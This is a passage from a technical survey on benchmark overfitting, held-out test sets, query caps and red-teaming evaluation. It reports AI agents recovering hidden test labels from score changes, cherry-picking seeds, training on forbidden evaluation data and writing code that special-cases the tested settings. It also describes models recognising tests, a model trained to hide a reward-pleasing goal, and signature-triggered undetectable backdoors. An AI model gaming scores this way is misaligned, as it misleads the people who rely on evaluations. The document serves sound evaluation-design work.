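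*Identical Runs, Different Results* (Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka, 2026) reports similar findings with other agents and models. In 312 runs, agents improved a program that predicts whether a flight will leave late. They could check their work up to 40 times per run on 100,000 labelled flights, while a million other flights from the same year stayed hidden. Ranking the runs by their scores on either set gave almost the same order (rank correlation 0.99), and choosing the best run by its visible score worked practically as well as choosing by its hidden score.

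On flights from the following year, however, the finished programs kept only a third of their improvement over the starting program. Testing on the hidden flights couldn't detect this drop because they came from the same year as the visible ones.

### Research agents that see the answers

Bertran and colleagues also tried to make their agents overfit. They gave the agents the labelled validation items and told them their sole objective was to maximise validation accuracy. For five of the eight tasks, they also made the validation set smaller. For example, they cut the CIFAR-10 set from 5,000 images to 200 and deliberately mislabelled a tenth of those.

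At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation result was more than 10% better than the holdout result. The agents had found that training on the validation items was the easiest way to raise the score. The overfitting was detectable because an agent with only a 128-token summary and no validation data couldn't reproduce the inflated results. This check flagged all 38 overfitted models and wrongly flagged 6 of the other 64.

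Every agent that received the aggressive instructions also received the labels, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the instructions. It also isn't really evidence about repeated querying, because these agents had no need to learn anything from scores.

Agents sometimes use answers they shouldn't, even without being pressured to. In Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka's experiment, agents were allowed to train only on the training file, but five of the 312 runs also trained on the labelled evaluation flights. Another five broke a different rule by computing features from the whole batch of flights they were scoring. The seven highest scores in the study all came from these ten runs.

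Testing on the hidden flights didn't reveal which runs had broken the rules. The five runs that had trained on evaluation flights scored AUCs between 0.786 and 0.829 on the hidden set (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect), while the best rule-abiding run scored 0.770. Those five models may have been better, because they had learned from more data and from the right year, but their scores were misleading as a comparison between agents that were all supposed to use the same data. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka found the violations by tracing the labels through every finished program.

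In a study by Chen and colleagues (2026), users watched a public score and repeatedly pressed agents to raise it. Across 34 tasks and 13 agents, agents in 403 runs raised the public score by a shortcut that didn't improve a hidden one. Stronger models used such shortcuts more often. Explicitly telling the agents not to use the public labels mostly stopped them from doing so.

### Nine agents and an unlimited scoring server

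*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, published in April 2026 by Wen, Qiu and colleagues at Anthropic, describes an experiment in which nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents had no access to the labels but could query the scoring server as often as they liked. The agents worked on an AI safety problem, how to train a strong model when the only available teacher is a weaker one, which stands in for people supervising AI systems more capable than themselves.

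The agents' score was the "performance gap recovered",

PGR = (result − weak teacher) / (ceiling − weak teacher),

where the ceiling is what the strong model achieves when it trains on correct labels. If the teacher is right 60% of the time and the ceiling is 80%, a result of 70% gives a PGR of 0.5. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning existing methods and reached 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, after a total of 800 hours of work that cost about $18,000.

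The agents worked in separate sandboxes, from which the researchers had removed the training and test labels. They sent predictions to a remote server, which returned PGR scores. There was no limit on submissions, and the agents found two ways to exploit the server.

- They trained the same model many times with different random seeds, kept the version with the best test score, and in an extreme case used it to train the next generation of models.
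- They estimated which test answers they were least sure of, picked the five most uncertain, and recovered those labels from changes in the score.

Recovering five labels probably added little by itself. Suppose the test has 1,000 items, the teacher scores 60%, and the ceiling is 80%. A model that is unsure about a yes-or-no question will be right about half the time anyway, so five recovered labels add about two and a half correct answers, or 0.0125 to the PGR. Choosing the highest-scoring of 20 seeds could add up to about 0.12 if the seeds' errors were unrelated, though in practice they would overlap a good deal. Under these assumptions, trying several seeds, which looks like ordinary practice, inflates the score more than deliberately extracting labels does.

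The agents also found shortcuts in the questions. On mathematics problems, the most common answer was usually right, so an agent could choose it and ignore the weak teacher. On coding problems, agents ran the code to see if it worked. The researchers hadn't predicted any of these tricks, and when they blocked some, the agents found others.

Wen and colleagues report that limiting submissions helped only when the limit was very strict, around 10 submissions over hundreds of hours of work. Under any practical limit, the agents budgeted their submissions more carefully but otherwise did the same things.

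This is plausible because recovering five labels takes only six submissions. With a limit of 100, agents can do their research and still have plenty of submissions left to recover labels. With a limit of 10, recovering five labels leaves only four submissions, so an agent has to choose between learning labels and testing its ideas. But the researchers give no scores for the different limits, so their evidence doesn't show how much a limit of 100 or 1,000 would have reduced the inflation.

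### What still worked on new data

Since the agents could query the test set freely, a PGR of 0.97 on that set is not an unbiased estimate. Better evidence comes from tasks the agents hadn't worked on. The researchers applied two methods the agents had developed for judging chat responses to mathematics and coding. They could adjust settings but not change the methods.

| | Chat (where the agents worked) | Mathematics | Coding |
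|---|---|---|---|
| Agents' best method | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.47 |
| Agents' second method | Not given | 0.75 | Worse than the weak teacher alone |

The figures for the new tasks come from Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), which also reports that 0.47 on coding was still double the human baseline. Anthropic says it detected and disqualified the entries that gamed the test. Most of the best method's success therefore can't have come from lucky seeds or stolen labels, because neither would help on a new task. The second method depended on the strong model's untrained guesses, which were much worse for code than for mathematics.

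A trial on a production model was less successful. When the researchers applied one of the agents' leading ideas to Claude Sonnet 4, the model's score rose by half a point, which was within the noise. They suspect this was because they tried only one idea and used a simple method to read the model's preferences. But they also accept that the agents tend to exploit features of the particular models and data they work with.

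The experiment's safeguard against this was inadequate. Each test set had one part that resembled the training data and another that was deliberately different. On mathematics and coding, the shortcuts worked on both parts, since choosing the most common answer can succeed on hard problems as well as easy ones. Wen and colleagues therefore recommend testing agents' ideas on entirely new datasets.

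### Programs that recognise the test

*Gaming Without an Attacker* (Gallego, 2026) studied a search in which no one asked the models to cheat and the models never queried the held-out test. The tasks were to speed up kernels, small programs that run on a graphics processor. Ten tasks came from scientific computing and twelve from cryptography.

In each round, a language model (Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro or GPT-5.5) rewrote the current best program, with instructions to make it work for any setting. The system timed the new version on a few settings, such as different problem sizes, and kept it if the combined score improved. After 10 to 15 rounds, Gallego tested the best program once on a held-out setting.

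Of 65 searches, 53 produced a program at least 5% faster than the original on the tested settings. On the held-out setting, 16 of those 53 programs showed no comparable gain, and some were slower than the original or gave wrong answers. Gallego sorts these problems into four kinds.

| What went wrong | Example | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| The program has a fast route for the tested settings and a neglected one for the rest | Opus 4.7 made one program 8.14 times as fast on the tested settings, but it ran at 0.90 times the original speed on the held-out one | 9 of the 16 |
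| The program gives wrong answers on settings the search never ran | Gemini's program was 36.5 times as fast, but a wrong constant made it fail on the held-out setting | 2 of the 16 |
| The method suits the tested data and loses its advantage on other data | Gemini's program was 6.87 times as fast on evenly spread data and 1.02 times on lopsided data | 3 of the 16 |
| The task description gave away the held-out setting, and the program has a special route for it | Gemini wrote a separate route for the exact hash function the description had named | 4 winners, all of which passed the held-out test |

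The other two of the 16 did not have this fault. The original program already ran close to the hardware's limit on the held-out setting, so there was little room for improvement.

Most of the fast routes were easy to see in the code, as instructions of the form "if the size is 256, do this", but some were not. In one case, Opus 4.7 rewrote a shared piece of code that the tested setting used three times and the held-out setting used fifteen times. The program became 2.1 times as fast in the tested setting, but in the held-out setting it ran out of fast memory and slowed to a third of its original speed. Nothing in the code referred to either setting, and the held-out setting did not appear in the model's written reasoning.

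Rules in the instructions didn't prevent this. One task prohibited building the settings into the program as constants, so the winning program read the setting when it ran and branched on the value, which the rule allowed. In Chen's study, an explicit instruction mostly worked, perhaps because it specified the behaviour to avoid and there was no equally good workaround.

### Hiding the settings again

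The descriptions of three tasks had revealed the held-out setting by mistake, so Gallego used them for a controlled experiment. He reran those tasks with all three models, once with the original description and once with the held-out setting removed from it.

Without the disclosure, all four special routes that had depended on it disappeared. The number of programs that passed the held-out test hardly changed, from seven of nine with the disclosure to eight of nine without it. On two of the tasks, the held-out setting needed much the same calculations as the tested ones, so a program without a special route still ran fast. On the third, the held-out setting needed different arithmetic. GPT-5.5's program ran at 2.31 times the original speed on that setting when the description named it but only 0.68 times when it didn't, so the disclosure had hidden a failure.

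Hiding the setting wasn't always enough. GPT-5.5 also prepared for a standard hash length that the revised description no longer mentioned, by tuning the program for every likely length. The program worked well, but the test had measured whether the model knew the standard, not whether its program could handle a setting the model didn't expect.

Gallego therefore advises evaluators to vary something undisclosed that nobody could list in advance. A given type of encryption has only a few standard settings, and a program can have a separate code path for each. Problem sizes work better if the evaluator avoids obvious choices. Two of the tests caught specialised programs by using sizes of 192 and 1,536, when the models had prepared for powers of two.

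He also proves a limit on what a program can gain by naming particular settings. If it names L of them, no single setting has a probability above μ, the test draws N settings at random, and recognising a setting changes its score by at most σ, the expected inflation is at most

2σL√(μ/N).

That is less than 2% of σ with 128 named settings, about 100,000 roughly equally likely settings, and 2,048 drawn for the test. The result doesn't cover programs that recognise a range, such as "any size below 1,000", or methods that suit one kind of data. For those, the evaluator has to run the program on a different kind of data.

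Gallego presents the study as evidence that these failures happen, but is cautious about how often they do. The study used one type of chip and ran each combination of task and model once. The 30% failure rate is based on 53 successes, so its margin of error is about 12 percentage points either way. An AI model graded the failures, and a second AI grader agreed on 15 of 21 cases. When Gallego repeated three of the searches, one produced the same drop on the held-out setting in a different way, and another no longer produced a faster program.

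### Why the findings differ

The studies put different submitters in front of different tests.

| | Submitter's aim | Feedback | Size of test | Access to items | Inflation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaggle competitions | Win on the private items | Public score | Thousands of items or more, with some exceptions | Questions but not labels | Usually under 1 point, even among top submissions |
| Bertran's agents, neutral instructions | Find a good model | Full score or one bit | Mostly 5,000 to 50,000 items | None | Small on all eight tasks |
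| Bertran's agents, aggressive instructions | Raise the validation score at all costs | Everything | Down to 200 items | Questions and labels | Over 10% at 38 of 102 checkpoints |
| Wen's agents | Raise the PGR | Full score, without limit | Not given | Questions but not labels | Label recovery and seed-picking, of unknown size |
| Gallego's searches | Run faster on the tested settings | Speed on each setting | About three settings | Program can read the setting | 16 of 53 gains didn't carry over |

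The number of queries is a poor guide to how much scores inflate. Kaggle's speech competition received more than seven submissions per public item and showed almost no inflation, while Gallego's searches used only three to five rounds per tested setting and often failed. A kernel can check which setting it is running and branch on it, but a conventionally trained speech recogniser has no simple way to treat one test recording differently from all others. The Kaggle submissions also came from many competing teams, who had no reason to share what they learned from their scores.

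The submitter's aim matters, but overfitting can happen without any intent to game the test. Kaggle participants had a reason to avoid overfitting because it could lose them the prize. Gallego's models were not told to game the test, but the search kept whichever programs ran faster on the tested settings and never penalised them for being slow on others.

Coarse feedback helps mainly when the test is large. In Bertran's experiment, honest agents lost nothing by getting one bit per query, and with 5,000 items one bit also gives a useful guarantee. It gives none with Gallego's three settings. He calculates that even if his system had returned one bit in each of ten rounds, the margin of error would have been wider than the whole range of possible scores. He would have needed about 530 settings to bring the margin down to a tenth of that range.

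None of these studies published how inflation changes with the number of permitted submissions. The evidence on caps is therefore limited to Kaggle's record, in which tens of thousands of submissions did little harm to large tests, and Wen's remark that determined agents got around every limit above about ten. A cap tight enough to stop an agent from recovering five labels will also stop most honest research. A looser cap still limits how many labels an agent can recover, which matters more on a test of 100 items than on one of 10,000.

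## What do held-out items and query limits achieve in red-teaming?

Unlike a benchmark, red-teaming has no fixed set of tasks. The tester looks for any kind of failure, tries whatever seems promising, and reports what went wrong so that the developer can repair it. Sharing findings with the developer is therefore the purpose of red-teaming, whereas sharing benchmark items with the developer is a leak.

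A red-teamer still has a reason to hold some prompts back. Seeing a prompt that made the model fail helps the developer fix the problem, but that prompt can no longer be used to test whether the fix works on prompts the developer hasn't seen.

### Testing a repair

Suppose a red-teamer finds 40 prompts on one theme that get a chatbot to give dangerous medical advice. They send a random 20 to the developer and hold back the other 20. The developer retrains the chatbot until it answers all 20 reported prompts safely. If it also answers 19 of the 20 held-out prompts safely, the repair probably covers this kind of failure. If it answers only 8 safely, the repair is mostly limited to the reported prompts.

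The tester should also run the held-out prompts several times on the old model. Chatbots' answers are partly random, so a prompt that caused a failure once may not do so again. If each held-out prompt causes a failure only half the time, about 10 of the 20 would pass on a second try without a repair, and a result of 8 would show no improvement.

If the held-out prompts are light rewordings of the reported ones, a very narrow repair will pass. A crude repair, such as refusing all medical questions, would pass on all 40 prompts but make the chatbot less useful. Adding harmless medical questions to the held-out set would show that the chatbot refuses those too.

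Held-out prompts, like any held-out set, become a less reliable test when the developer checks repairs against them repeatedly. If each of 20 prompts fails half the time and the developer tries ten repairs that achieve nothing, the best of the ten would show about 13 passes instead of 10, purely by chance. Limiting how often the developer can run these checks is therefore useful. Limiting the red-teamer's own queries is counterproductive, because it leaves more failures undiscovered.

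### What a clean result proves

Sometimes a tester finds no failures. If a model fails on a fraction p of prompts, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent prompts is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives an upper limit on the failure rate with 95% confidence:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

For 300 prompts the limit is about 1%. If the true rate were any higher, a clean result would occur less than 5% of the time.

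| Prompts without a failure | Upper limit on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 20 | 14% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 12,000 | 0.025% |

A cap on queries therefore limits how much reassurance a tester can give. With 100 prompts, they can't show that the failure rate is below 3%, however safe the model is. Even a 1% rate may be too high for a popular product, which could fail 1,000 times a day if users sent it 100,000 such prompts daily.

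As with benchmark items, the prompts have to be independent. If 300 prompts are really 30 prompts reworded ten times each, the limit may rise to about 10%.

Above all, the limit applies only to prompts drawn in the same way as the test prompts. Suppose one prompt in 100,000 causes a failure. A random sample of 300 has only a 0.3% chance of including one. But someone who studies each answer before writing the next prompt isn't sampling at random, and might find a failure within a dozen attempts if the answers offer useful hints. A clean result from the random sample would still apply to ordinary users, but not to someone searching this way.

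*AILuminate* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes a preliminary study by the company PRISM Eval, which built a tool that adjusts its prompts in response to a model's behaviour. In fewer than five steps, the prompts' success rate rose from 8% to 78%. Methods that worked on one model were often less effective on another, so a fixed list of prompts is unlikely to find every model's weak points. PRISM Eval was testing its own product, but bias alone is unlikely to explain such a large increase.

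Adapting queries to a scoring server's results makes a model look better than it is, whereas adapting them to a model's responses in red-teaming makes it fail more often than it would for ordinary users. That higher failure rate is the right measure if the worry is a determined attacker.

### AILuminate's hidden prompts

AILuminate, a safety benchmark from the industry nonprofit MLCommons, uses held-out prompts on a large scale. It tests how chatbots respond to people seeking dangerous, illegal or otherwise undesirable content in 12 categories, such as violent crime, self-harm and privacy. MLCommons randomly divided the English version's 24,000 prompts into a practice set and an official set of 12,000 each, with 1,000 prompts per category in each set.

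Developers can use the practice set to find and fix failures, and the official set then tests those fixes on new prompts of the same kind. MLCommons' *Robust Assessment Standard* says the official prompts are hidden to prevent overfitting. MLCommons' *Technical Users* describes four versions of the test.

| Version | Prompts | Grader | Can the developer publish the result? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demo | 1,200, public | Open-source model | No |
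| Offline practice | 12,000, on request | Open-source model | No |
| Online practice | 12,000 | MLCommons' private grader | No |
| Official | 12,000, confidential | MLCommons' private grader | Yes |

MLCommons' documents differ on where the demo prompts come from. *Technical Users* calls them a 10% sample of the official test, which would mean that a tenth of the secret prompts were public. Ghosh and colleagues say they come from the practice set, as does MLCommons in its release announcement. The practice set is the more likely source, because *Technical Users* also lists the official prompts as confidential.

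MLCommons let its suppliers write some prompts as variants of an original "seed" prompt, so a random split could put variants of one seed in both the practice set and the official test. The official test would then include prompts similar to ones developers had practised on, and their fixes would seem to work more broadly than they did. The same three main suppliers also wrote both sets, so the official test doesn't show how a model handles prompts from other writers.

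For a closed model, the official prompts also have to pass through the developer's servers. MLCommons keeps some prompts in reserve and can rotate them into the official set to see whether models do worse on them than on the older ones. According to a questionnaire in the paper by Ghosh and colleagues, it doesn't let developers run the official test on demand, but it hadn't adopted a strict limit on the number of evaluations per developer and wasn't searching the internet for leaked prompts. It also hadn't added canaries, marked pieces of text that would help reveal whether a model had trained on the test.

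The remaining protection comes from rules. Developers must not raise a model's score through methods that don't make it correspondingly safer, such as training it to refuse whole topics because they appear in the test. The model they advertise must have the same weights, system prompt and safety features as the one MLCommons tested. Even an accidental breach can lead to a permanent ban.

MLCommons' *AILuminate Messaging Guidelines* prohibit publishing any unofficial result and require anyone quoting an official grade to state the language, version and system. The ban on unofficial results means that developers can't publicise a high score on prompts they have practised on. But it also covers outsiders, so a researcher who found that a model did badly on the public prompts couldn't publish that as an AILuminate result.

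### How much the grades reveal

AILuminate officially grades a model from Poor to Excellent, both overall and in each category. A model earns Excellent if at most 0.1% of its responses break the rules. The other grades compare its rate of violations with a reference system's. Very Good means less than half the reference rate, Good means between half and one and a half times that rate, and Fair and Poor mean more than one and a half times.

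Each grade is a coarse score that carries at most about 2.3 bits. Thirteen grades carry at most 30 bits, compared with about 120 for exact violation counts in the 12 categories. The true figure is lower because the grades models receive don't cover the whole scale. On version 1.0, no model earned Excellent, and MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* gives Very Good to both Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the small open model Gemma 2 9B.

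A developer has less need to extract hidden answers from a safety test than from a mathematics test. Developers already know that a chatbot shouldn't explain how to make a nerve agent, and a model that refused every request would have almost no violations. They would gain more from learning the prompts and how the grader judges borderline responses.

The grader is a group of language models that vote on each response, and MLCommons keeps its details secret. A developer with a copy could use it as a filter, blocking any response it would mark as a violation, and get a perfect score with a model that wasn't perfectly safe. The same grader judges responses in the online practice test, which gives developers some information about it. *Technical Users* mentions no cap on the number of practice runs. Repeated runs could show a developer which styles of answer the grader accepts, without revealing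 any official prompts.

Some of this is already public. Under the published rules, financial or medical advice is acceptable with a suitable disclaimer, and the grader doesn't check whether the advice is correct. So a developer could improve its model's grade in that category by adding disclaimers.

The grades themselves reveal very little. The practice test probably reveals more about the grader, and running a closed model through its developer's API reveals every official prompt to the developer. Coarse grades also give honest readers little information. The grader often marks safe responses as violations, and Ghosh and colleagues warn that the margin of error for one model can span several grades.

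### The same models under attack

The prompts in the main test are written as if by two kinds of user, one naive and one with a basic knowledge of AI safeguards. Neither is an expert who adapts to the model's answers, and Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge that such an expert would get substantially more unsafe responses.

MLCommons has since added a jailbreak test, which uses prompts designed to get past a model's safeguards. Its *Jailbreak T2T Benchmark v0.5* reports results for 39 unnamed systems. Under attack, 35 received a lower grade than on the ordinary safety prompts, six of them by two grades, and none did better than Good. On the page's scale, Good covers violation rates from 7.7% to 23.1%, so a developer could cut its model's violations by almost two-thirds without improving the grade.

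The same systems did much worse on prompts from a different source, which supports the warning about clean results. Even these worse results may understate the risk from an attacker who adapts to each system. MLCommons also cautions that the grader makes too many errors for high-stakes decisions. MLCommons keeps the attack prompts secret to avoid helping attackers, a reason that doesn't apply to ordinary benchmarks.

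In June 2026, MLCommons still listed the safety test as version 1.0 and the jailbreak test as a draft, version 0.5, although it had planned to fully release the jailbreak test in the first quarter of that year. By then, AILuminate had covered 109 models across all its versions, according to MLCommons' *The Widening Gap Between AI Safety and AI Security*.

### Anthropic's auditing game

Held-out cases can also show why a model behaves as it does. Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) describes an experiment with a model that had a secret goal. Developers often train chatbots with a reward model, a separate model that scores responses by imitating human judgement. Anthropic's researchers invented 52 errors that reward models might make. One was giving high scores to recipes that contain chocolate, even omelette recipes.

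The researchers trained Claude 3.5 Haiku on documents describing all 52 errors as real, then trained it to exploit 47 of them and held out the other five. The model also exploited errors it had never practised exploiting, which suggests that it had learned a general goal of pleasing reward models instead of 47 separate habits. Because the model had read about the five held-out errors, the researchers also tested it on new errors introduced only during the test. Red-teamers likewise use held-out cases to judge whether a repair is general.

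The researchers also trained the model to conceal its goal. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing how it had been trained. The teams had different levels of access to the model and its training data. After an initial period, each team learned of one of the 52 behaviours and had to explain its cause and list other behaviours with the same cause.

Three teams succeeded by finding the small part of the training data that described the errors. They could then get the full list of errors by reading that data or asking the model. The team without access to the training data failed, although querying the model produced clues. The model behaved oddly in many ways and rated its own sycophancy at 8.5 out of 10, and its responses sometimes showed that it was avoiding the subject of reward models.

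On the fastest team, one researcher found the relevant data in 90 minutes, using a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into recognisable concepts and searching for any related to worrying AI behaviour. Anthropic later found that searching the training data by meaning worked equally well. The tool worked better when the investigation started from a particular oddity. Searching the data for text like the chocolate omelette recipe turned up only more recipes, but the concepts active while the model wrote the recipe included errors in reward models.

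Four teams are too few to show how much access to training data helps. If access made no difference and exactly one team failed, there would still be a one in four chance that it was the team without the data. The teams also differed in their access to the model and presumably in skill. Anthropic advises against drawing strong conclusions from the teams' relative performance, and points out that a real model's training data may not contain a small set of documents that explains everything.

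The game shows that testers can observe a model's strange behaviour without working out its cause. That is a reason to give them more than black-box access, as Charnock and colleagues recommend, but the game doesn't show how much more access they need.

### When the developer recognises the test

Anthropic's model behaved oddly towards everyone, including the testers. A dishonest developer could instead recognise test queries by the evaluator's account, or by thousands of similar prompts arriving in a row, and handle them with special care. Similarly, software in Volkswagen's diesel cars recognised emissions tests and ran the pollution controls fully only during them.

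This undermines a clean result. Suppose the developer recognises a share r of the test prompts and makes sure that the model never fails on them. The tester then sees a failure rate of (1 − r)p instead of p, so the upper limit from n clean prompts becomes

p ≈ 3 / (n(1 − r)).

With 300 prompts, the limit is 1% if the developer recognises none of them, 5% if it recognises 80%, and meaningless if it recognises them all. Sending more prompts helps only if some of them go unrecognised.

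The model may also recognise a test without help from its developer. The International AI Safety Report (2026) finds that some models can distinguish tests from real use and change their behaviour accordingly.

A related problem arises when a company has to stand by the answers it gave an auditor but can change all its others. Tom Yan and Chicheng Zhang introduced "manipulation-proof" auditing for this problem in *Active Fairness Auditing* (2022), a paper on checking whether a model treats groups of people equally. An audit is manipulation-proof if every model that fits the recorded answers would get nearly the same result.

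Whether this is possible depends on how flexible the models are. Suppose a lender has to approve everyone above a certain income, and there are 1,000 possible cut-offs. An auditor who halves the range each time can find the cut-off in ten queries. The lender then can't depart from that cut-off for other applicants without contradicting its earlier answers. But if its model can give any answer to any applicant, the auditor can't be certain about any other applicant after ten answers.

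In *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?*, Godinot and colleagues (2024) proved that no method of choosing queries beats picking them at random when the model is flexible enough to fit any data. Large language models are probably much closer to this case than to the lender's single cut-off. Choosing prompts cleverly can still help a red-teamer find failures, but it can't guarantee how the model will respond to all other prompts.

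### Behaviour that queries cannot find

A tester can miss a backdoor even if their queries look exactly like everyone else's. Guessing a ten-digit trigger is slow but possible in principle. But in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved that someone who trains a model can hide a backdoor that no feasible number of queries will reveal.

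Their construction relies on digital signatures, the codes that software companies attach to updates to prove where they came from. Anyone can check a signature, but only the holder of a secret key can produce one. The altered model checks its input for a valid signature. If it finds one, it gives the answer that the person who planted the backdoor wants. Otherwise, it behaves exactly like the original model. To find an input on which the two models differ, a tester would have to forge a signature.

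The proof assumes that secure digital signatures exist and that the tester has limited computing power. Most cryptographers accept the first assumption, and the second is true of every real tester. The proof also assumes that the tester can only send queries. Someone who could read the model's workings might notice the part that checks signatures.

The result concerns classifiers with a deliberately planted backdoor, and it is not evidence that ordinary training produces such backdoors by accident. It is compatible with the 1% limit from 300 clean prompts, because ordinary users will practically never include a valid signature in a prompt. The danger comes from the person with the key, because random samples don't represent that person's prompts.

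Access to the weights isn't always enough to detect a backdoor either. For some simple training methods, Goldwasser and colleagues constructed a different backdoor that stays hidden even from someone who can read all the weights and the training data. Their proof relies on stronger cryptographic assumptions, and the methods it covers are far simpler than those used to train large language models.

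## How can an evaluator limit what leaks, and at what cost?

No set of queries can rule out a backdoor that only its owner can trigger. Evaluators have more control over the leaks a test creates.

| Measure | Flow it reduces | How it fails | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Submission caps | Labels to the submitter | Submitters open extra accounts, or use an attack that needs few queries | Honest submitters test fewer ideas |
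| Coarse or one-bit feedback | Labels to the submitter | On a small test, even one bit per query leaves a wide margin of error | Submitters can't see how big a gain was or where the model went wrong |
| Added noise | Labels to the submitter | Submitters average it out by repeating queries | Rankings are less precise, especially on small tests |
| Single-use final sets | Labels to the submitter | The developer of a closed model still receives the questions | Each result rests on fewer items |
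| Replacement of used items | Items to the developer; labels to the submitter | New items are too much like the old ones, or harder or easier | Experts have to keep writing questions |
| Freshly generated items | Items to the developer; labels to the submitter | Developers train on the pattern behind the items | Works only for tasks that a program can create and grade |
| Transcript review | None directly, but it can catch people or agents exploiting a leak | Some cheating leaves no trace in the transcript | Reviewers' time; more people and programs see the items |

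None of these measures does much to stop a tester from learning a model's internals. A cap on queries would slow the attack that recovers a model's hidden dimension, but it would also make a red-teamer's failure to find problems less informative.

An evaluator who adds noise to scores also needs to cap the number of submissions. If the server adds fresh noise to every score, a submitter can cut the noise to a fifth by sending the same model 25 times and averaging the results.

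Adding noise can still make other safeguards work on small tests. Chaibub Neto and colleagues simulated an attack on the Ladder, which shows a new score only if it clearly beats the previous best. The simulated contest had about 40 patients on the leaderboard, each with 1,000 measurements, and the researchers shuffled the outcomes so that none of the measurements could predict them. The attacker submitted one model per measurement, kept the last one that changed the Ladder's record, then tried adding each of the other measurements to it, and so on. After ten rounds, the model's error on the leaderboard was about 0.4, on a scale where always predicting the average scores 1. Its expected error on new patients was still close to 1.

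The researchers' remedy, LadderBoot, redraws the leaderboard's patients at random several times, with repeats allowed, and releases the average score. A single redraw adds noise about as large as the score's own standard error, and averaging four redraws halves that noise. Too many redraws let the attack work again, while too few make the score too noisy to help honest participants. A cap on submissions would also have helped, since the attack used nearly 10,000 over ten rounds.

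### Three ways to spend 3,000 items

Suppose an evaluator has 3,000 items and a developer wants to submit up to 20 models. After each one, the evaluator returns only "improved" or "not improved", and it stops after five improvements. The one-bit formula from Bertran and colleagues gives the margin of error:

1. By the fifth improvement, there are C(19, 4) = 3,876 possible transcripts of the server's answers.
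2. The five improvements share a total failure probability of 5%, so each gets 1%.
3. The margin at the fifth improvement is √(ln(2 × 3,876 / 0.01) / (2 × 3,000)) = √(13.56 / 6,000) ≈ 0.048, or 4.8 points.

With 300 items, the same calculation gives 15 points.

The evaluator could instead divide the 3,000 items at random into five sets of 600 and use each set once. Each model is then scored on items that did not influence it, so the margin does not have to account for possible transcripts. The margin for each score is √(ln(2 / 0.01) / (2 × 600)) = √(5.30 / 1,200) ≈ 0.066, or 6.6 points. After each test, the evaluator can return any feedback, even every item with its graded answer, because the next set contains none of those items.

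A third plan suits a contest where only the final result counts. The evaluator keeps 750 items for one final test and lets the developer use the other 2,250 freely. The final score has a margin of 5.0 points.

| Plan | Margin with 3,000 items | Margin with 300 items | What the developer learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| One bit per submission, up to five improvements | 4.8 points | 15 points | Whether each model beat the best so far |
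| Five single-use sets | 6.6 points | 21 points | Everything about five tests |
| A quarter of the items kept for one final test | 5.0 points | 16 points | Everything about the practice items, and one final score |

The one-bit plan is best for a developer who wants to try many ideas and needs to know only which is best. It also detects small gains well, because every model answers the same questions. If two models with about 50% accuracy are both right or both wrong on 85% of the items, the difference between their scores has a standard error of about 0.7 points on the same 3,000 items. If each model answers a different set of 600 items, the standard error is about 2.9 points, and a real gain of 2 points would look like a loss about a quarter of the time. Running the older model on the new set as well would reduce this standard error to about 1.6 points.

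However, a developer who makes steady progress could use up the five improvements in five submissions. The one-bit plan also depends on the questions staying secret, and with a closed model the evaluator would send the same 3,000 questions to the developer's servers up to 20 times. If a single-use set leaks, the evaluator loses 600 questions but keeps the unused sets.

Single-use sets are also better for a developer who needs to know why a model failed. Five sets are enough to test all 20 of the developer's models if it sends them in five fixed batches of four. The four models in each batch share a set, and the margin for all 20 scores is 7.5 points.

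### What breaks a budget

The 4.8-point guarantee holds only if the developer learns nothing else about the 3,000 items. These are the margins for the one-bit plan when the developer does learn more.

| What happens | Margin |
|---|---|
| Everything goes to plan | 4.8 points |
| Five accounts use the full budget on the same items and share the answers | About 9 points |
| The evaluator publishes an exact score after each run, and the developer is on its fourth model version | About 10 points |
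| The 3,000 items are really 600 questions, each reworded five times | About 11 points |
| The server marks each answer right or wrong | No useful limit |

With five accounts, the last model can depend on five sets of answers instead of one. Getting back to 4.8 points would take about 10,500 items. In the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge, a 2026 contest described below, all of a team's submissions count against one shared budget, according to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*, which also set a date for freezing teams before the contest closed. AIcrowd's *Townhall Summary & Recording* explains that teams could merge during the first phase. A merged team combines what its members have learned from earlier scores. None of these rules stops separate teams from privately sharing what they have learned.

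When an evaluator reuses a test set on a new model version, the developer already knows the earlier results and may have used them to develop the new model. This is easy to overlook because each test looks like a fresh start. NIST addresses a version of this problem in its GenAI challenges. The rules allow a system to adapt itself while it processes the test data but forbid it from carrying what it learned into later runs.

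Reworded items also undermine single-use sets, because the marked paper from the first test helps with the second if versions of the same question appear in both. The evaluator has to keep all versions of a question in the same set, which leaves 120 distinct questions per set and raises the margin from 6.6 points to about 15.

Marking each answer does the most damage. On a yes-or-no test, a single submission would reveal all 3,000 labels.

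### Replacing used items

An evaluator that can't replace the whole test at once can replace part of it after each round. Suppose it retires 600 of the 3,000 items each time and adds 600 new ones. Each item then stays in the test for five rounds, and the evaluator can compare a model's scores on the old and new items. For a model with about 50% accuracy, the difference has a standard error of about 2.3 points, so an advantage of 5 points or more on the old items would be unlikely to arise by chance.

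A drop in scores on the new questions might still mean that they are harder. To check, the evaluator can use its own machines to run a model with published weights that was released before any of the questions, old or new, existed. If that model's score drops by the same amount, the new questions are harder. The evaluator can then use the result to adjust scores so that readers can compare one year's models with the next year's.

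At a hypothetical $200 to write and check each question, replacing 600 would cost $120,000 per round. DualChem, a recent government test that Scale AI built with CAISI (since renamed CAISSI), contains 600 chemistry questions that experts curated and PhD-level evaluators reviewed, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. Those 600 questions are enough for one of the five single-use sets. Scale has already evaluated about 30 models on them.

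Organisers can't always replace a test set. Chaibub Neto and colleagues point out that many medical contests rely on clinical trials or large groups of patients that would be hard to assemble again. Organisers of these contests have to make the first test set last.
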